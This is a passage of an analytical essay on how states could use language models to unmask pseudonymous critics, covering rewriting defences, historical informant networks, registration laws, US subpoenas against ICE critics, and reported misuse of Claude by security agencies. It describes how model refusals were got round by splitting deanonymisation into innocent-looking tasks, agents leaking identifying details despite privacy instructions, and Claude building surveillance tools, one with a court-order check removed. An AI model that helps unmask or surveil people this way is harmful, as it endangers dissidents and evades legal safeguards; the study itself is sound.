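All this assumes that the government cares whether it identifies the right people. Anastasopoulos and Lian think it should, because punishing innocent people shows everyone that obedience doesn't keep them safe. If silence is as dangerous as speech, fear gives people no reason to stay silent.

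But speaking and keeping quiet would have to be about equally dangerous, and in these examples speaking is far more dangerous. If the country has 100 million people and the 3,000 wrong names are drawn from them at random, a bystander's chance of being named is 0.003%. A critic's chance is 27% if every account has a match. In the bottom row of the table, where eleven names in twelve are wrong, a critic's chance is still about 0.27%, or 90 times a bystander's. Someone who wanted only to be safe would keep quiet in either case.

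However, people hear about particular arrests, not these rates, and if most of those arrested turn out to have written nothing, the public may reasonably conclude that the police are guessing. A program that matches on profession, city and hobbies will also tend to confuse a critic with people who resemble the critic, such as colleagues in the same hospital department. That might lead colleagues to press one another to keep quiet, or give a whole profession a shared grievance.

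Anastasopoulos and Lian describe both reactions. They use the term "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. Citizens who believe the algorithm sees everything censor themselves far beyond what the state could monitor. They lose that belief when they watch it fail, and their fear can quickly turn to anger. Anastasopoulos and Lian support this with cases but don't measure how many visible mistakes it takes to cause this shift, so their essay doesn't show which reaction would dominate.

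A wrong match can also be useful to an official. In 2022, during a banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan, local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. The codes gave officials a medical pretext for detaining people they had chosen for other reasons. A computer-generated link to an anonymous post could also be used as a pretext, and an official who wanted one would have no reason to insist on 99% precision.

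### Rewriting the text

Writers can also use language models to defend themselves, most simply by having one rephrase each post before they publish it. Zhang and Zhang tested this against their own style-matching agent. When the agent had to pick out one journalist's articles from a mixed set, plain paraphrasing reduced its score only from 0.83 to 0.76. They then had the agent explain which habits it had used to identify the journalist, and used the explanation to guide the rewriting. The score fell to 0.56, close to chance.

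This protects a single article better than it protects an account. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier Reddit experiment in which a program put the true author among its top eight guesses 2% of the time when given one comment and 93% when given sixteen. A habit too faint to notice in one comment becomes obvious when it recurs in many. Rewriting the comments one at a time doesn't solve this, because the traces of the author's style left in each rewrite also add up.

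Ma and colleagues therefore rewrote posts in batches. A model produced several versions of each post, and a program chose the combination that made the batch least like another batch by the same user and most like other people's writing. They tested this on 250 bloggers, with sixteen posts in each batch. When two older tools rewrote each post separately, the attacker still had the right blogger among its top eight guesses 94% of the time with one tool and 84% with the other. Batch rewriting reduced this to 61%, compared with about 3% for random guessing. Ma and colleagues warn that making someone sound like other users may lead an attacker to name one of those users instead.

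These attackers compared writing habits, whereas agents with a search engine look mainly for facts. Wen and Li tested several defences against such agents, using 143 of their imaginary interviews with real people. They chose only interviews that at least one of twelve set-ups had already solved, which is why the success rate without any defence is so high:

| Defence | Average share of people identified |
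|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar items | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marked as risky | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the agent to respect privacy | 21.6% |

Masking, the usual method for releasing data, gave little protection because ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a period of years were enough to identify someone. After masking, at least one agent could still identify 85% of the people. False details worked better and defeated every agent on 44 of the 143 interviews. But some agents detected that a detail contradicted the rest, treated it as a transcription error and kept the right name. A dissident who publishes false details also risks readers catching the lie.

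The most successful rewriting system in these tests is AURA, described in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*. First, a model with web search looks for details in the text that could identify the speaker. Another model repeatedly rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details, and this shows which passages need to change. The system then drafts several replacements for each passage and selects the version that reveals the least.

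The researchers tested AURA on the 53 Anthropic interviews that they had already linked to people. Three different agents then tried to identify the people from the rewritten versions. They identified between none and seven of the 53 with AURA's best settings, 26 to 40 with ordinary masking, and 11 to 33 with a single rewrite by a language model. The single rewrite hid people less well when the instructions were detailed, probably because they also told the model what to preserve.

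AURA protected speakers but lost some of what they had said. The researchers listed 4,758 pairings of a fact about a speaker with something the speaker had said, and checked how many a reader could still recover after rewriting. AURA's main versions kept 72% to 76% of them, and single rewrites kept 87% to 97%. A method that swaps words at random to give a mathematical guarantee of privacy stopped every attack at its strictest setting, but a reader could recover none of the pairings. AURA's rewriting step worked equally well with open-weight models that a person could run on their own computer, so they would not have to send the draft to an AI company. AURA still searched the web for identifying details, which a dissident might not want to do from home.

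Rewriting did almost nothing in a third test, which used people's conversations with chatbots. Some services pass a user's questions to an AI company without revealing who sent them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) asked whether the company could identify the sender by comparing the questions with earlier ones from named customers. They collected more than 175,000 real conversations from over 25,000 people and treated the most recent quarter as anonymous.

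The attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the programmers using coding assistants who had an earlier named history, and for up to about 10% of the general chatbot users who had one. Random guessing achieved at most 5% and 1%, respectively. At the setting the researchers chose, the attack also wrongly linked 10% of the people with no such history, a rate far too high for scanning a whole population. The figure for programmers is also uncertain because it is based on only about 30 people.

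Pham and colleagues then applied a tool that disguises style, another that removes names and verbal quirks, and a third that adds text meant to confuse the matching software. None meaningfully changed how many people the attack identified, probably because linking one conversation is enough to identify someone, and the programmers had an average of 27 each. If a defence cut the chance of linking each conversation to 5%, and the chances were independent, the attacker would still link at least one conversation for three in four people.

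AURA and the tools that Pham and colleagues tested did different jobs, so they aren't direct alternatives. AURA removed identifying facts from one long document per person, whereas the other tools left the subject matter in place across dozens of short documents. A pseudonymous account that has posted for years is more like the second case, and its owner would have to remove identifying facts from every post about as thoroughly as AURA did from each interview.

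### Fewer details and shorter-lived accounts

A writer can also reveal less. The Reddit film test suggests that this works, since people who had discussed few of the same films in both places were much harder to link. But it takes discipline, because writers must judge each detail in combination with everything they have already posted.

Changing accounts often keeps any one history short. It also makes the attacker's named samples less useful if the writer lets time pass, since Pham and colleagues found that their attack was less successful with older samples. But an attacker may be able to link the accounts. When Pham and colleagues tried to group anonymous conversations by author, without naming anyone, they scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines. Desai and colleagues similarly found that a single new Reddit comment was often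 enough to lead to a prolific user's old account.

Throwaway accounts therefore suit a person who has written little elsewhere and has one thing to report. They work poorly for an organiser, because followers in a country with an active secret police may suspect that a new account is a trap.

### Scraping limits and refusals

Companies control the remaining defences. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast outsiders can download posts, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. These measures would make it harder to build a pool of millions of accounts, but they wouldn't affect the copies people already have. The researchers made their split Reddit accounts from comment archives that anyone can download from a file-sharing site. An agent investigating one person needs only that person's posts and a few searches, so its activity looks much like normal browsing.

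AI companies could have their models refuse to identify people. Daniel Paleka, one of Lermen's co-authors, told CyberScoop that AI generally should not limit its users, but that identifying people is an exception because one person's freedom stops where another's begins. Paleka said a model can now search someone's online footprint for signs of nationality, location or employer in five seconds, for pennies.

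AI models' refusals have so far been easy to get around. Zhang and Zhang found that GPT-4.1 usually rejected an open request to deanonymise an author but would often compare an article's style with that of known authors. An earlier attack on the Anthropic interviews avoided refusals by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks. Lermen and colleagues attacked the same interviews without needing to do this, and the agents that attacked AURA's rewritten interviews never refused either. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can block deanonymisation, because their own pipeline consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which millions of customers do for ordinary reasons.

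The last row of Wen and Li's table shows what happened when agents were told not to identify anyone, which gives an idea of what a built-in restriction might achieve. Two of the strongest set-ups then identified nobody, but another still named half of the people, and Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more than it had without the instruction. When agents withheld a name, it had already appeared in their search results in 37% of cases, and in 58% they described the person's job, institution or other distinguishing details anyway. An interrogator could use this information to finish the search by hand, and a government running an open-weight model would leave the instruction out.

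### Voices that are already known

These defences work best for someone who hasn't yet said much. They are less useful to a dissident with a following, because people follow the account for its content. For example, a nurse might report under a pseudonym that a hospital has run out of insulin. A language model can rewrite every sentence and hide the nurse's punctuation habits. But without the hospital, the drug and the date, nobody can check the report or act on it, and including those details narrows the candidates to the hospital's staff.

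The older posts are a bigger problem. The nurse may have mentioned a training course in 2019 and a sister's wedding in 2021, when finding the author from such remarks would have taken an investigator days. The tools are now much better. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42% of the people with web search, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. The nurse can delete the account, but not the copies of the posts in other people's archives. Starting again under a new name means either losing the audience or telling followers where to find the new account, and then the police can find it too.

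## What informant networks cost and what they achieved

For most of the twentieth century, a government needed people to listen to what others said in order to identify its critics. Few countries did this as thoroughly as East Germany. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had a large staff of officers and used informants who reported on their colleagues, friends and fellow pupils. Networks like this show roughly how much a state would once spend to learn who disagreed with it. Historians and economists have used the records that some of them left to study whether the knowledge helped the state.

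### Staff and informants in three countries

By 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees, according to BStU, the agency that took charge of its files. In a population of 16.4 million, that was one employee for every 180 people. *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*, from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, puts the number of informants in 1989 at about 189,000, or one for about every 90 citizens.

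*The Stasi Files Unveiled* gives a figure of 174,000 Stasi informants for the same year. That was the accepted estimate until the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised it to 189,000, as DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports. He also estimated that 620,000 people informed for the Stasi over its history. These figures exclude people who informed for the ordinary criminal police.

The Soviet security service, the KGB, used far fewer people in Lithuania. Harrison (2019), in *Contracting for Counterintelligence*, reports that the KGB had 1,181 officers and staff there in 1961. They ran 2,904 "agents", who had signed an agreement and taken a codename, and 2,531 "trusted persons", who had signed nothing. The number of informants per resident doubled during the 1960s. The historian Kristina Burinskaitė, quoted in LRT's *KGB collaborators in Lithuania misunderstood*, puts the number of agents at 5,000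 to 6,000 at any one time, which fits a doubling of the 1961 figure. She doubts that all of them were active, since officers may simply have added some names to the list.

The best-known estimates for present-day China come from the political scientist Minxin Pei, who pieced them together from local government yearbooks. In China Leadership Monitor, Pei estimates that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people serve as general informants, most of them unpaid. According to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), Pei estimates that the main domestic political police has only about 100,000 officers, whereas China would need 8.4 million to match the Stasi's share of the population.

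| Country | Population | Full-time staff | Staff per 1,000 people | Informants | Informants per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1988–89 | 16.4 million | 91,000 | 5.5 | 189,000 | 11.5 |
| Soviet Lithuania, 1961 | 2.7 million | 1,181 | 0.4 | 5,435 | 2 |
| China, recent | 1.4 billion | 100,000 | 0.07 | 9.8–15.4 million | 7–11 |

The staff figures exaggerate the gap between East Germany and China. The Stasi figure includes foreign intelligence staff, passport officers and bodyguards, while the Chinese figure excludes the separate Ministry of State Security and about two million uniformed police.

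The informants also do different kinds of work. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that only about 3% of what China's general informants report concerns political enemies, such as dissidents or followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The rest concerns possible trouble in society at large. The police also run their own informants, whom the table omits. A police gazette from Shaanxi province suggests that about a tenth of these infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, while the others watch places such as railway stations or pass on what they hear.

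### What it took to run an informant

Most Stasi informants were not paid a regular wage. They got occasional bonuses, or presents such as flowers and books that were hard to find in shops.

In *The Price of Collaboration*, Piotrowska (2020) used the files of almost 300 informants to study what raised the rewards the Stasi gave them. Some parts of East Germany could receive West German television and others could not, largely because of geography. Piotrowska reasoned that Western news would make people less willing to inform and the Stasi more eager to have informants, both of which should raise the price. Informants in areas with reception did receive about 70 East German marks more a year, roughly the cost of an annual television subscription.

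Paying that extra 70 marks to all 189,000 informants would have cost the Stasi about 13 million marks a year, or about 145 marks for each full-time employee, far less than a month's wages. Total pay was higher, since the 70 marks is only a difference between regions, but the result suggests that growing discontent did not make informants unaffordable.

The heavier demand was on officers' time. Harrison examined 21 KGB reports on informants in Lithuania, nearly all from the early 1960s. Officers first had to work out what sort of person they needed, find one and investigate that person's past. Two-thirds of the 21 had something in their own or their family's history that made them vulnerable, such as wartime collaboration with the Germans or armed resistance to Soviet rule. Officers then obtained a written agreement from the recruit and began the training.

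The KGB in the port of Klaipėda wanted one recruit, a music student codenamed "Neris" who spoke fluent German, to befriend foreign sailors. Her handler taught her how to start and steer a conversation, but the sailors only flirted with her and brought her presents. The handler then spent a long time talking to her about morality, family and friendship, until she came across as serious and businesslike. Ships' officers began to seek her out, and one asked her where the local factories were. The KGB wrote up successes like this one as examples of good practice, but other files in the same archive describe plenty of unproductive agents and incompetent handlers.

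The Stasi also had to keep replacing informants. *The Stasi Files Unveiled* puts turnover at about 10% a year, so the Stasi needed more than 17,000 new informants annually to keep the network the same size. In the Rostock district, it closed 2,431 informant files between January 1987 and October 1989. The informant had broken off contact in only 16% of these cases. Usually the Stasi dropped people it found unproductive, unsuitable, or too old or ill.

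The network's reputation also made it more expensive. Soviet citizens knew that informants existed but not who they were, and Harrison found that people sometimes rejected a stranger's friendship on suspicion alone. Each informant therefore had to be trained to win people's trust, whereas a program can read public posts without it.

### Two employees at Twitter

Saudi Arabia found it quicker to bribe people who could look up who was behind an account. According to an FBI criminal complaint from November 2019, two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, opened users' private data on behalf of Saudi officials, including email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses from which people had logged in.

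Abouammo, who managed Twitter's relations with media figures in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and at least $200,000. A jury convicted him in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000. Alzabarah, an engineer, accessed the data of more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015, according to the complaint. Saudi police had already sent Twitter emergency requests about at least 33 of them. He flew to Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him.

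Abouammo received the $242,000 and looked up only a handful of accounts, so each one cost tens of thousands of dollars. Alzabarah looked up nearly all of the 6,000 accounts, and the complaint gives no comparable price for his work. Dividing $242,000 by 6,000 gives about $40 an account, but that figure is misleading because it combines one man's payment with the other's lookups.

The information the Saudis bought was also better evidence than a language model's guess. A phone number can lead straight to its owner, even if the owner has never posted a personal detail. But the scheme depended on two people in the right jobs, and it stopped working once Twitter noticed.

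### The price of watching and the price of a name

Pei's figures allow a rough estimate of what China spends on each person it watches. Two watch lists, one run by the police and the other probably by Communist Party committees, together contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, or slightly under 1% of the population. The people listed include repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of groups that the state calls cults. The lists contain 73 to 127 people for each political police officer. If an officer costs $20,000 a year, an invented figure, the officers alone cost about $160 to $270 a year for each person on the lists.

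Watching someone more closely costs much more. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the National People's Congress, local authorities may assign a team of five to watch one person. At the same invented salary, two weeks of this costs about $3,800. A web-searching AI agent produces a correct name for about $4 to $16 if a quarter of its searches succeed.

These prices are for different services. The officers follow people whose names they already know, month after month. The agent supplies a name once, so police who used it would still have to pay to follow the person afterwards.

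Informants also did things that linking cannot do. They heard what people said at home and at work, including people who never wrote anything down. Their handlers could send them back with a new question, such as who had printed a leaflet or whether a couple planned to flee. According to the Bundesarchiv, they joined opposition groups and took part in what the Stasi called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. This meant breaking up a group or wearing down a person without an arrest, for example by spreading a rumour that one member was a spy.

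Linking pseudonymous accounts to their owners has some advantages over using informants. An informant can't overhear someone who lives alone and posts at night. Pei thinks the biggest weakness of the Chinese surveillance system is that it watches known threats but can't foresee unknown ones, and that the system works much less well abroad, where the Communist Party has little hold over people. A pseudonymous account often belongs to a critic the state doesn't know about, and linking works the same wherever that critic lives.

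More names could also burden the police. Pei thinks Chinese surveillance works well because its lists of people to watch are short, and that it could be overwhelmed if another 1% of the population turned to protest. Unmasking several million online critics would lengthen the lists in a similar way, unless the police ignored most of the new names or only issued warnings.

### What spying did to trust

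The Stasi's records show how many informants it had in each county, which has let economists compare places where it spied more with places where it spied less. A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informants in counties that were already troubled. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) therefore compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The Stasi organised its work by district, so similar counties a few kilometres apart could have quite different numbers of informants. The paper also uses a statistical technique meant to isolate differences in spying that came from the Stasi's administration rather than from local conditions.

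They found that people in counties with more informants trusted one another and public institutions less, and that this lasted long after reunification. According to *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages*, a summary from Siegloch's research institute, ZEW, people from heavily spied-on counties also stayed unemployed longer, had lower monthly incomes and were less likely to become self-employed.

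The border comparison makes it unlikely that older differences between regions explain all of this. But every county had informants, so the study can't show what East Germans would have been like without any spying. It also measures trust after the regime fell. From 1992 people could read their own files, and many discovered that a friend or colleague had reported on them. Some of the distrust may come from that discovery rather than from the surveillance itself.

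Harrison thinks distrust helped keep communist governments safe, because people who feared that any listener might be an informant were less likely to find others willing to protest. Harrison doubts that the KGB intended to create this distrust, since its informants needed people to trust them.

State unmasking of pseudonymous accounts would probably spread less distrust between people than informants did, because writers would have reason to fear their own old posts but not their friends. Lichter and colleagues measured the loss of trust caused by a network in which any acquaintance might be a spy, so their results are weak evidence about the social effects of automated linking.

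### Officers, priests and strikes in Poland

The best-known study of surveillance and protest under communism originally found that surveillance increased protest, even though the distrust it creates should make protest rarer. A correction in *Does State Repression Spark Protests* (Hager and Krakowski 2024) has since left the study's main causal result much weaker.

Researchers counted secret police officers in the 297 municipalities of Upper Silesia, an industrial region in southern Poland, and 276 strikes there by the independent trade union Solidarity and its allies between 1980 and 1986. Each extra officer in a municipality was associated with 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations more protest, depending on which differences between places and years the researchers accounted for. A standard deviation measures how much protest typically varied.

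Because the police may have sent more officers where they expected strikes, Hager and Krakowski used an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the amount of surveillance but should have no other effect on protest. Their instrument was the presence of Catholic priests whom the secret police had pressed into spying on their parishioners in the early years of communist rule. These priests helped to recruit more informants. The Church opposed the regime and decided where priests served, so it was largely a matter of chance whether a town had a priest whom the police could recruit. Using this method, they estimated that each extra officer raised protest by 0.154 standard deviations.

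Hager and Krakowski had allowed for local conditions, such as wealth and industry, in only the first of the calculation's two steps. When they allowed for them in both, the effect fell to 0.038. The margin of error now runs from a small decrease to an increase of about 0.14, so this test no longer shows whether surveillance raised protest. They point out that the test was only one of several pieces of evidence and rests on few observations. But the other pieces are mostly correlations, which the instrument was meant to check.

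They also drew on interviews and on 62 testimonies by dissidents, in which anger was the emotion most closely tied to surveillance. Some people protested openly to prove that they were not informants. Kazimierz Świtoń joined an opposition group in Katowice in 1977, and its members trusted him only after he took part in a public hunger strike. These accounts show that surveillance can provoke people, but they come from those who resisted and would not include people whom fear had kept quiet.

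A second result became stronger after the correction. Where there were more officers, people did less of what Hager and Krakowski call sabotage, which meant shirking on the unpaid Saturday work the state demanded. The corrected estimate is a fall of 0.171 standard deviations per officer. They suggest that protest leaders discouraged shirking to avoid giving the police an excuse to intervene. But Solidarity was founded only in 1980, and the data on Saturday work run from 1975 to 1979. Fear of getting caught is a simpler explanation, although few of their interviewees mentioned it.

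Even if surveillance did raise protest in Poland, unmasking might not have the same effect. Hager and Krakowski think the Polish police provoked people because their spying was visible, constant and intrusive. They speculate that digital surveillance would cause less anger, because people can't see it, and would give them less reason to prove their loyalty, because it doesn't depend on informants. People would still see an arrest over an old anonymous post, even if they didn't see the search that led to it.

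### The Stasi in 1989

In 1989 the Stasi had more employees than ever, yet the government it protected collapsed within weeks that autumn. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces did not stop them. Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. Parliament renamed the Stasi on 17 November, but protesters later occupied its offices and secured the files.

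The Stasi failed even though it knew who its opponents were. In a report of 1 June 1989, it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, and put the hard core at about 60 people. It also had informants at the top of the new parties, including Ibrahim Böhme, who helped found East Germany's Social Democratic party that October.

Most of the 70,000 people in Leipzig belonged to no group and were on no list of organisers. Once a protest cascade had brought them onto the streets, knowing the names of 2,500 activists was of little use. Stopping them would have required force on a large scale, and the government could no longer count on Soviet troops to help, as they had in 1953. Feffer (2014), in *Dealing with the Stasi*, suggests that the Stasi also held back because it seems to have expected a deal that would keep East Germany going for longer.

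China had a milder version of this problem during the November 2022 White Paper protests against its pandemic controls. Pei told Cheung that the protests began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and that the police in Shanghai had to wait for orders from Beijing. Pei thinks this delay mattered because a government that does not act within 24 hours will face copycat protests. Better information about individual critics would not have made the orders arrive sooner.

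The Stasi probably helped keep East Germany's communists in power. The country had no nationwide uprising between 1953 and 1989, and Harrison counts mass surveillance among the reasons communist states outlasted other modern dictatorships. But the Wall and the Soviet army were also there for most of that time, and their effects are hard to separate from the Stasi's. Poland had a much smaller secret police relative to its population, and its communists lost power only a few months before East Germany's. This suggests that the withdrawal of Soviet support mattered more in 1989 than the number of informants.

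Surveillance may still make a regime less likely to fall in ordinary years, when the active opposition numbers a few thousand and the police have time to visit each of them. Unmasking would also be most useful to a government then. By the time 70,000 people are marching openly, the police have little need to identify the people behind pseudonyms.

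## What governments could already identify, and what language models add

Many governments already had better ways to identify people before language models could do it from their posts. A phone company or social network usually knows more about its customers than they reveal in writing, and a government with power over the company can demand that information. Language models matter mainly for identifying speakers whom governments can't identify through such demands.

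### Registration, disclosure and interception

The most direct method is to make people identify themselves before they can post. China has required real-name registration for internet services since at least 2012, according to *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the latest annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House. Users can still choose a nickname under such a rule, but the company running the service knows who they are even if their readers don't.

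Police can often identify a user by phone number too. They can do this if the platform registers users by number and the phone company checked the buyer's identity document when it sold the SIM card. China and Russia require these checks. Vietnam's Decree 147, in force since December 2024, requires social networks to verify users by phone number or national identity number before letting them post.

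Laws meant to protect children may bring registration to more countries. Turkey's parliament passed a bill in April 2026 to keep children under 15 off social media, though it still lacked full approval at the end of May. Platforms would have to check ages through e-Devlet, the government's digital identity portal. Adults would have to prove their age too, so Vesteinsson expects the bill to tie every account to a real name. By June 2026, 10 of the 38 countries in the survey had proposed, passed or introduced age checks for social media or other non-pornographic content.

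Some people get around identity checks. After Australia banned under-16s from social media in December 2025, 85% of the under-16s in one early survey said they still used it, and some teenagers had got past the age-checking software. A check against a state register is harder to get past, but a person can still borrow a SIM card or use a foreign site that doesn't require identification.

A government that controls the network can learn something about the users of foreign sites even if the sites refuse to cooperate. In July 2025 Kyrgyzstan ordered every internet provider to route international traffic through one state-run company. Even when traffic is encrypted, the network operator can usually see which service a customer contacted and when, and can compare those times with the times of posts. A virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another computer, hides the destination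 from the operator.

Many governments have therefore tried to restrict VPNs. The survey's previous edition, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), covered 72 countries. Authorities in 21 of them had tried to block VPNs or similar tools, according to TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption*. In March 2026, Russian authorities reportedly told internet providers to bar people who use VPNs. Soon afterwards, the research group RKS Global found that many mainstream Russian services were checking their users for signs of a VPN. A service that knows its customers' names could tell the police which of them use VPNs, but not what they wrote.

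Iran cut most of its population off from the internet for about 88 days in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked the country. In May providers began selling "Internet Pro", which restored access to the global internet at five times the normal price. Subscribers had to consent to surveillance by the authorities.

Spyware, a program secretly installed on someone's phone or computer, can show who runs an account because it records what the person types. But the attacker first has to know whose phone to infect. Commercial vendors offer help with that step. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites a leaked brochure that journalists obtained in 2023. In it, a company called S2T offered to infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups with fake accounts, copy the membership lists and then try to break into members' devices.

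### Accounts that these methods miss

A Chinese critic who posts on X through a reliable VPN may leave no record that a Chinese company can hand over. But the posts are public, and the same person may have written for years on Chinese platforms that have their legal name through real-name registration. The government could collect posts from those platforms and use a language model to compare the writing of a large pool of named people with the critic's posts on X.

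A careful critic's accounts would be harder to match than the split Reddit accounts that Lermen and colleagues used, because people are likely to write differently where they know the police can identify them. Even so, real-name laws and language models probably identify people better together than either alone, so a country with strict registration could still gain from cheap unmasking.

Registration and interception also work mainly from the day they begin. A government that starts recording traffic in 2026 can't recover connections from 2016 unless somebody kept the logs, but posts from 2016 may still be online or in an archive. Turkey's bill would put names on old accounts that are still in use, but not on abandoned ones. Text-based linking therefore threatens people who spoke freely before a crackdown, including under an earlier, milder government.

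Domestic registration does not cover exiles. Their home government usually knows the prominent ones, who speak under their own names. It is less likely to know which members of a large diaspora write for an exile newspaper under a pen name, and information about those people's jobs, schools and home towns may also be public.

States with weak technical services seem to have the most to gain from language models. A model could have helped the Egyptian police look for the administrators of the Khaled Said page, either by searching the administrators' posts for clues or by writing the interception software the police lacked. A weak state that uses a model to write such software has less need to guess who wrote a post from its prose.

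### American demands to identify critics of ICE

In a democracy, users can ask a court to stop a platform from handing over records that officials want. Since 2025 the US government has repeatedly tested this protection. Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported in The New York Times that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas in recent months. These sought the names, email addresses and phone numbers behind accounts that criticised Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or posted its agents' locations. Agencies issue administrative subpoenas without a judge, and companies can decline to comply. Google, Meta and Reddit complied with some.

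In one case, DHS subpoenaed Meta on 11 September 2025 for information about Montco Community Watch, a pair of Facebook and Instagram accounts that warned roughly 10,000 followers in Pennsylvania about ICE activity. Meta told the account owner on 3 October that it would hand over the information unless it received proof of a court challenge within ten days. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a challenge on 16 October, and a judge quickly ordered Meta not to comply, according to Butler Eagle's *A federal judge blocked Facebook from giving information to DHS*. At a hearing in January, a government lawyer argued that DHS had the power to investigate threats to its officers. DHS withdrew the subpoena two days later.

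DHS withdrew other demands after they were challenged. The Intercept (2025) reported that another judge had told Meta not to release data on Instagram accounts in California while a challenge was pending, and DHS dropped that demand. Reddit objected to three subpoenas covering 11 users in the second half of 2025, and DHS withdrew them, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In February 2026, DHS withdrew a demand for data on a man who had emailed an ICE lawyer about an immigrant's case. His lawyers knew of four similar challenges, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026).

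The judges in the Meta cases issued only temporary orders protecting the people who sued. DHS withdrew its subpoenas before the judges could decide whether they were lawful. Steve Loney, an ACLU lawyer who represented some of the users, told the Times that this let the department keep issuing subpoenas without being ordered to stop.

The known cases probably make the protection look stronger than it is. EFF notes that such subpoenas usually become public only when a company tells the user and the user goes to court, or when the company lists them in a report. Someone who ignored Meta's notice, or couldn't find a lawyer in ten days, would not appear among the successes. EFF's *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (2026) includes one clear failure, in which Google gave ICE information about an international student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest.

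In 2026 the government shifted to grand jury subpoenas. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges. Prosecutors usually issue its subpoenas without a judge, and secrecy rules make them harder to challenge. The Intercept (2026) reported in April that one such subpoena had ordered Reddit to appear before a grand jury in Washington. Bloomberg's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* reported that some of these subpoenas required companies to deliver the records to an ICE office.

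*Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) describes a Reddit user who had commented on a post about an immigration officer in Minnesota. DHS issued a subpoena but withdrew it when the user challenged it. The government then obtained a grand jury subpoena for much of the same information. The user's challenge is now before a federal appeals court, under seal.

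Four users of Bluesky, X and Meta's platforms filed a class action in November 2026 to stop the whole investigation. ACLU of DC's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) reports 35 known subpoenas and suggests the true number is much higher. According to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026), one plaintiff had written "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting, which prosecutors might call a threat. Another, a college student, had sworn at ICE and President Trump on X. The government's written answer is due on 14 December, and the hearing is on 6 January.

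Language models could let officials avoid these procedures by identifying users from their public posts. The platform would receive no request it could refuse, and the user would get neither notice nor ten days to sue. The search would produce a probable name rather than a subscriber record. That might be enough for officials who only wanted to question someone or add them to a database, but prosecutors would still need better evidence to get a conviction.

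The method would also fail to identify the people behind some of the accounts that DHS most wanted to unmask. Montco Community Watch mostly passed on sightings of ICE agents, and such posts reveal little about the operators' jobs or education. A student's personal account probably contains far more clues. The method therefore makes court protection less valuable to people who chat about their lives, while those who publish carefully still benefit from it.

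### How security agencies used Claude

Anthropic's threat report gives the most detailed public account of governments using a language model for surveillance. Between January and July 2026, the company found and banned the users involved. It chose the most notable and novel cases for the report, so they don't show how common any practice is.

Two of the operations built tools for unmasking people. A unit in Qom, Iran, used Claude to write a tool for unmasking users of a messaging service, another that turned phone numbers into identities, and a Firefox extension that harvested identities from social networks while disguised as a prayer-times utility. Claude refused when openly asked to profile people, but it complied with many of the requests for surveillance software.

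In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice when they switch SIM cards, flag people who use VPNs and match individuals against the national biometric register. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the court-order check removed from the feature that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the system kept running because it used language models installed on local computers.

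In both countries, Claude was used to program the tools. Once finished, they identify people from phone numbers, voices and account data, as older surveillance systems do.

Most of the other operations used Claude to analyse people the state could already name, or accounts it could already see, more cheaply. An Iranian organisation linked to the Qom unit, with offices across the provinces and seven departments, claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Both units fed a case-management system called Arman, in which a person's file had a tab marked "action" and held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

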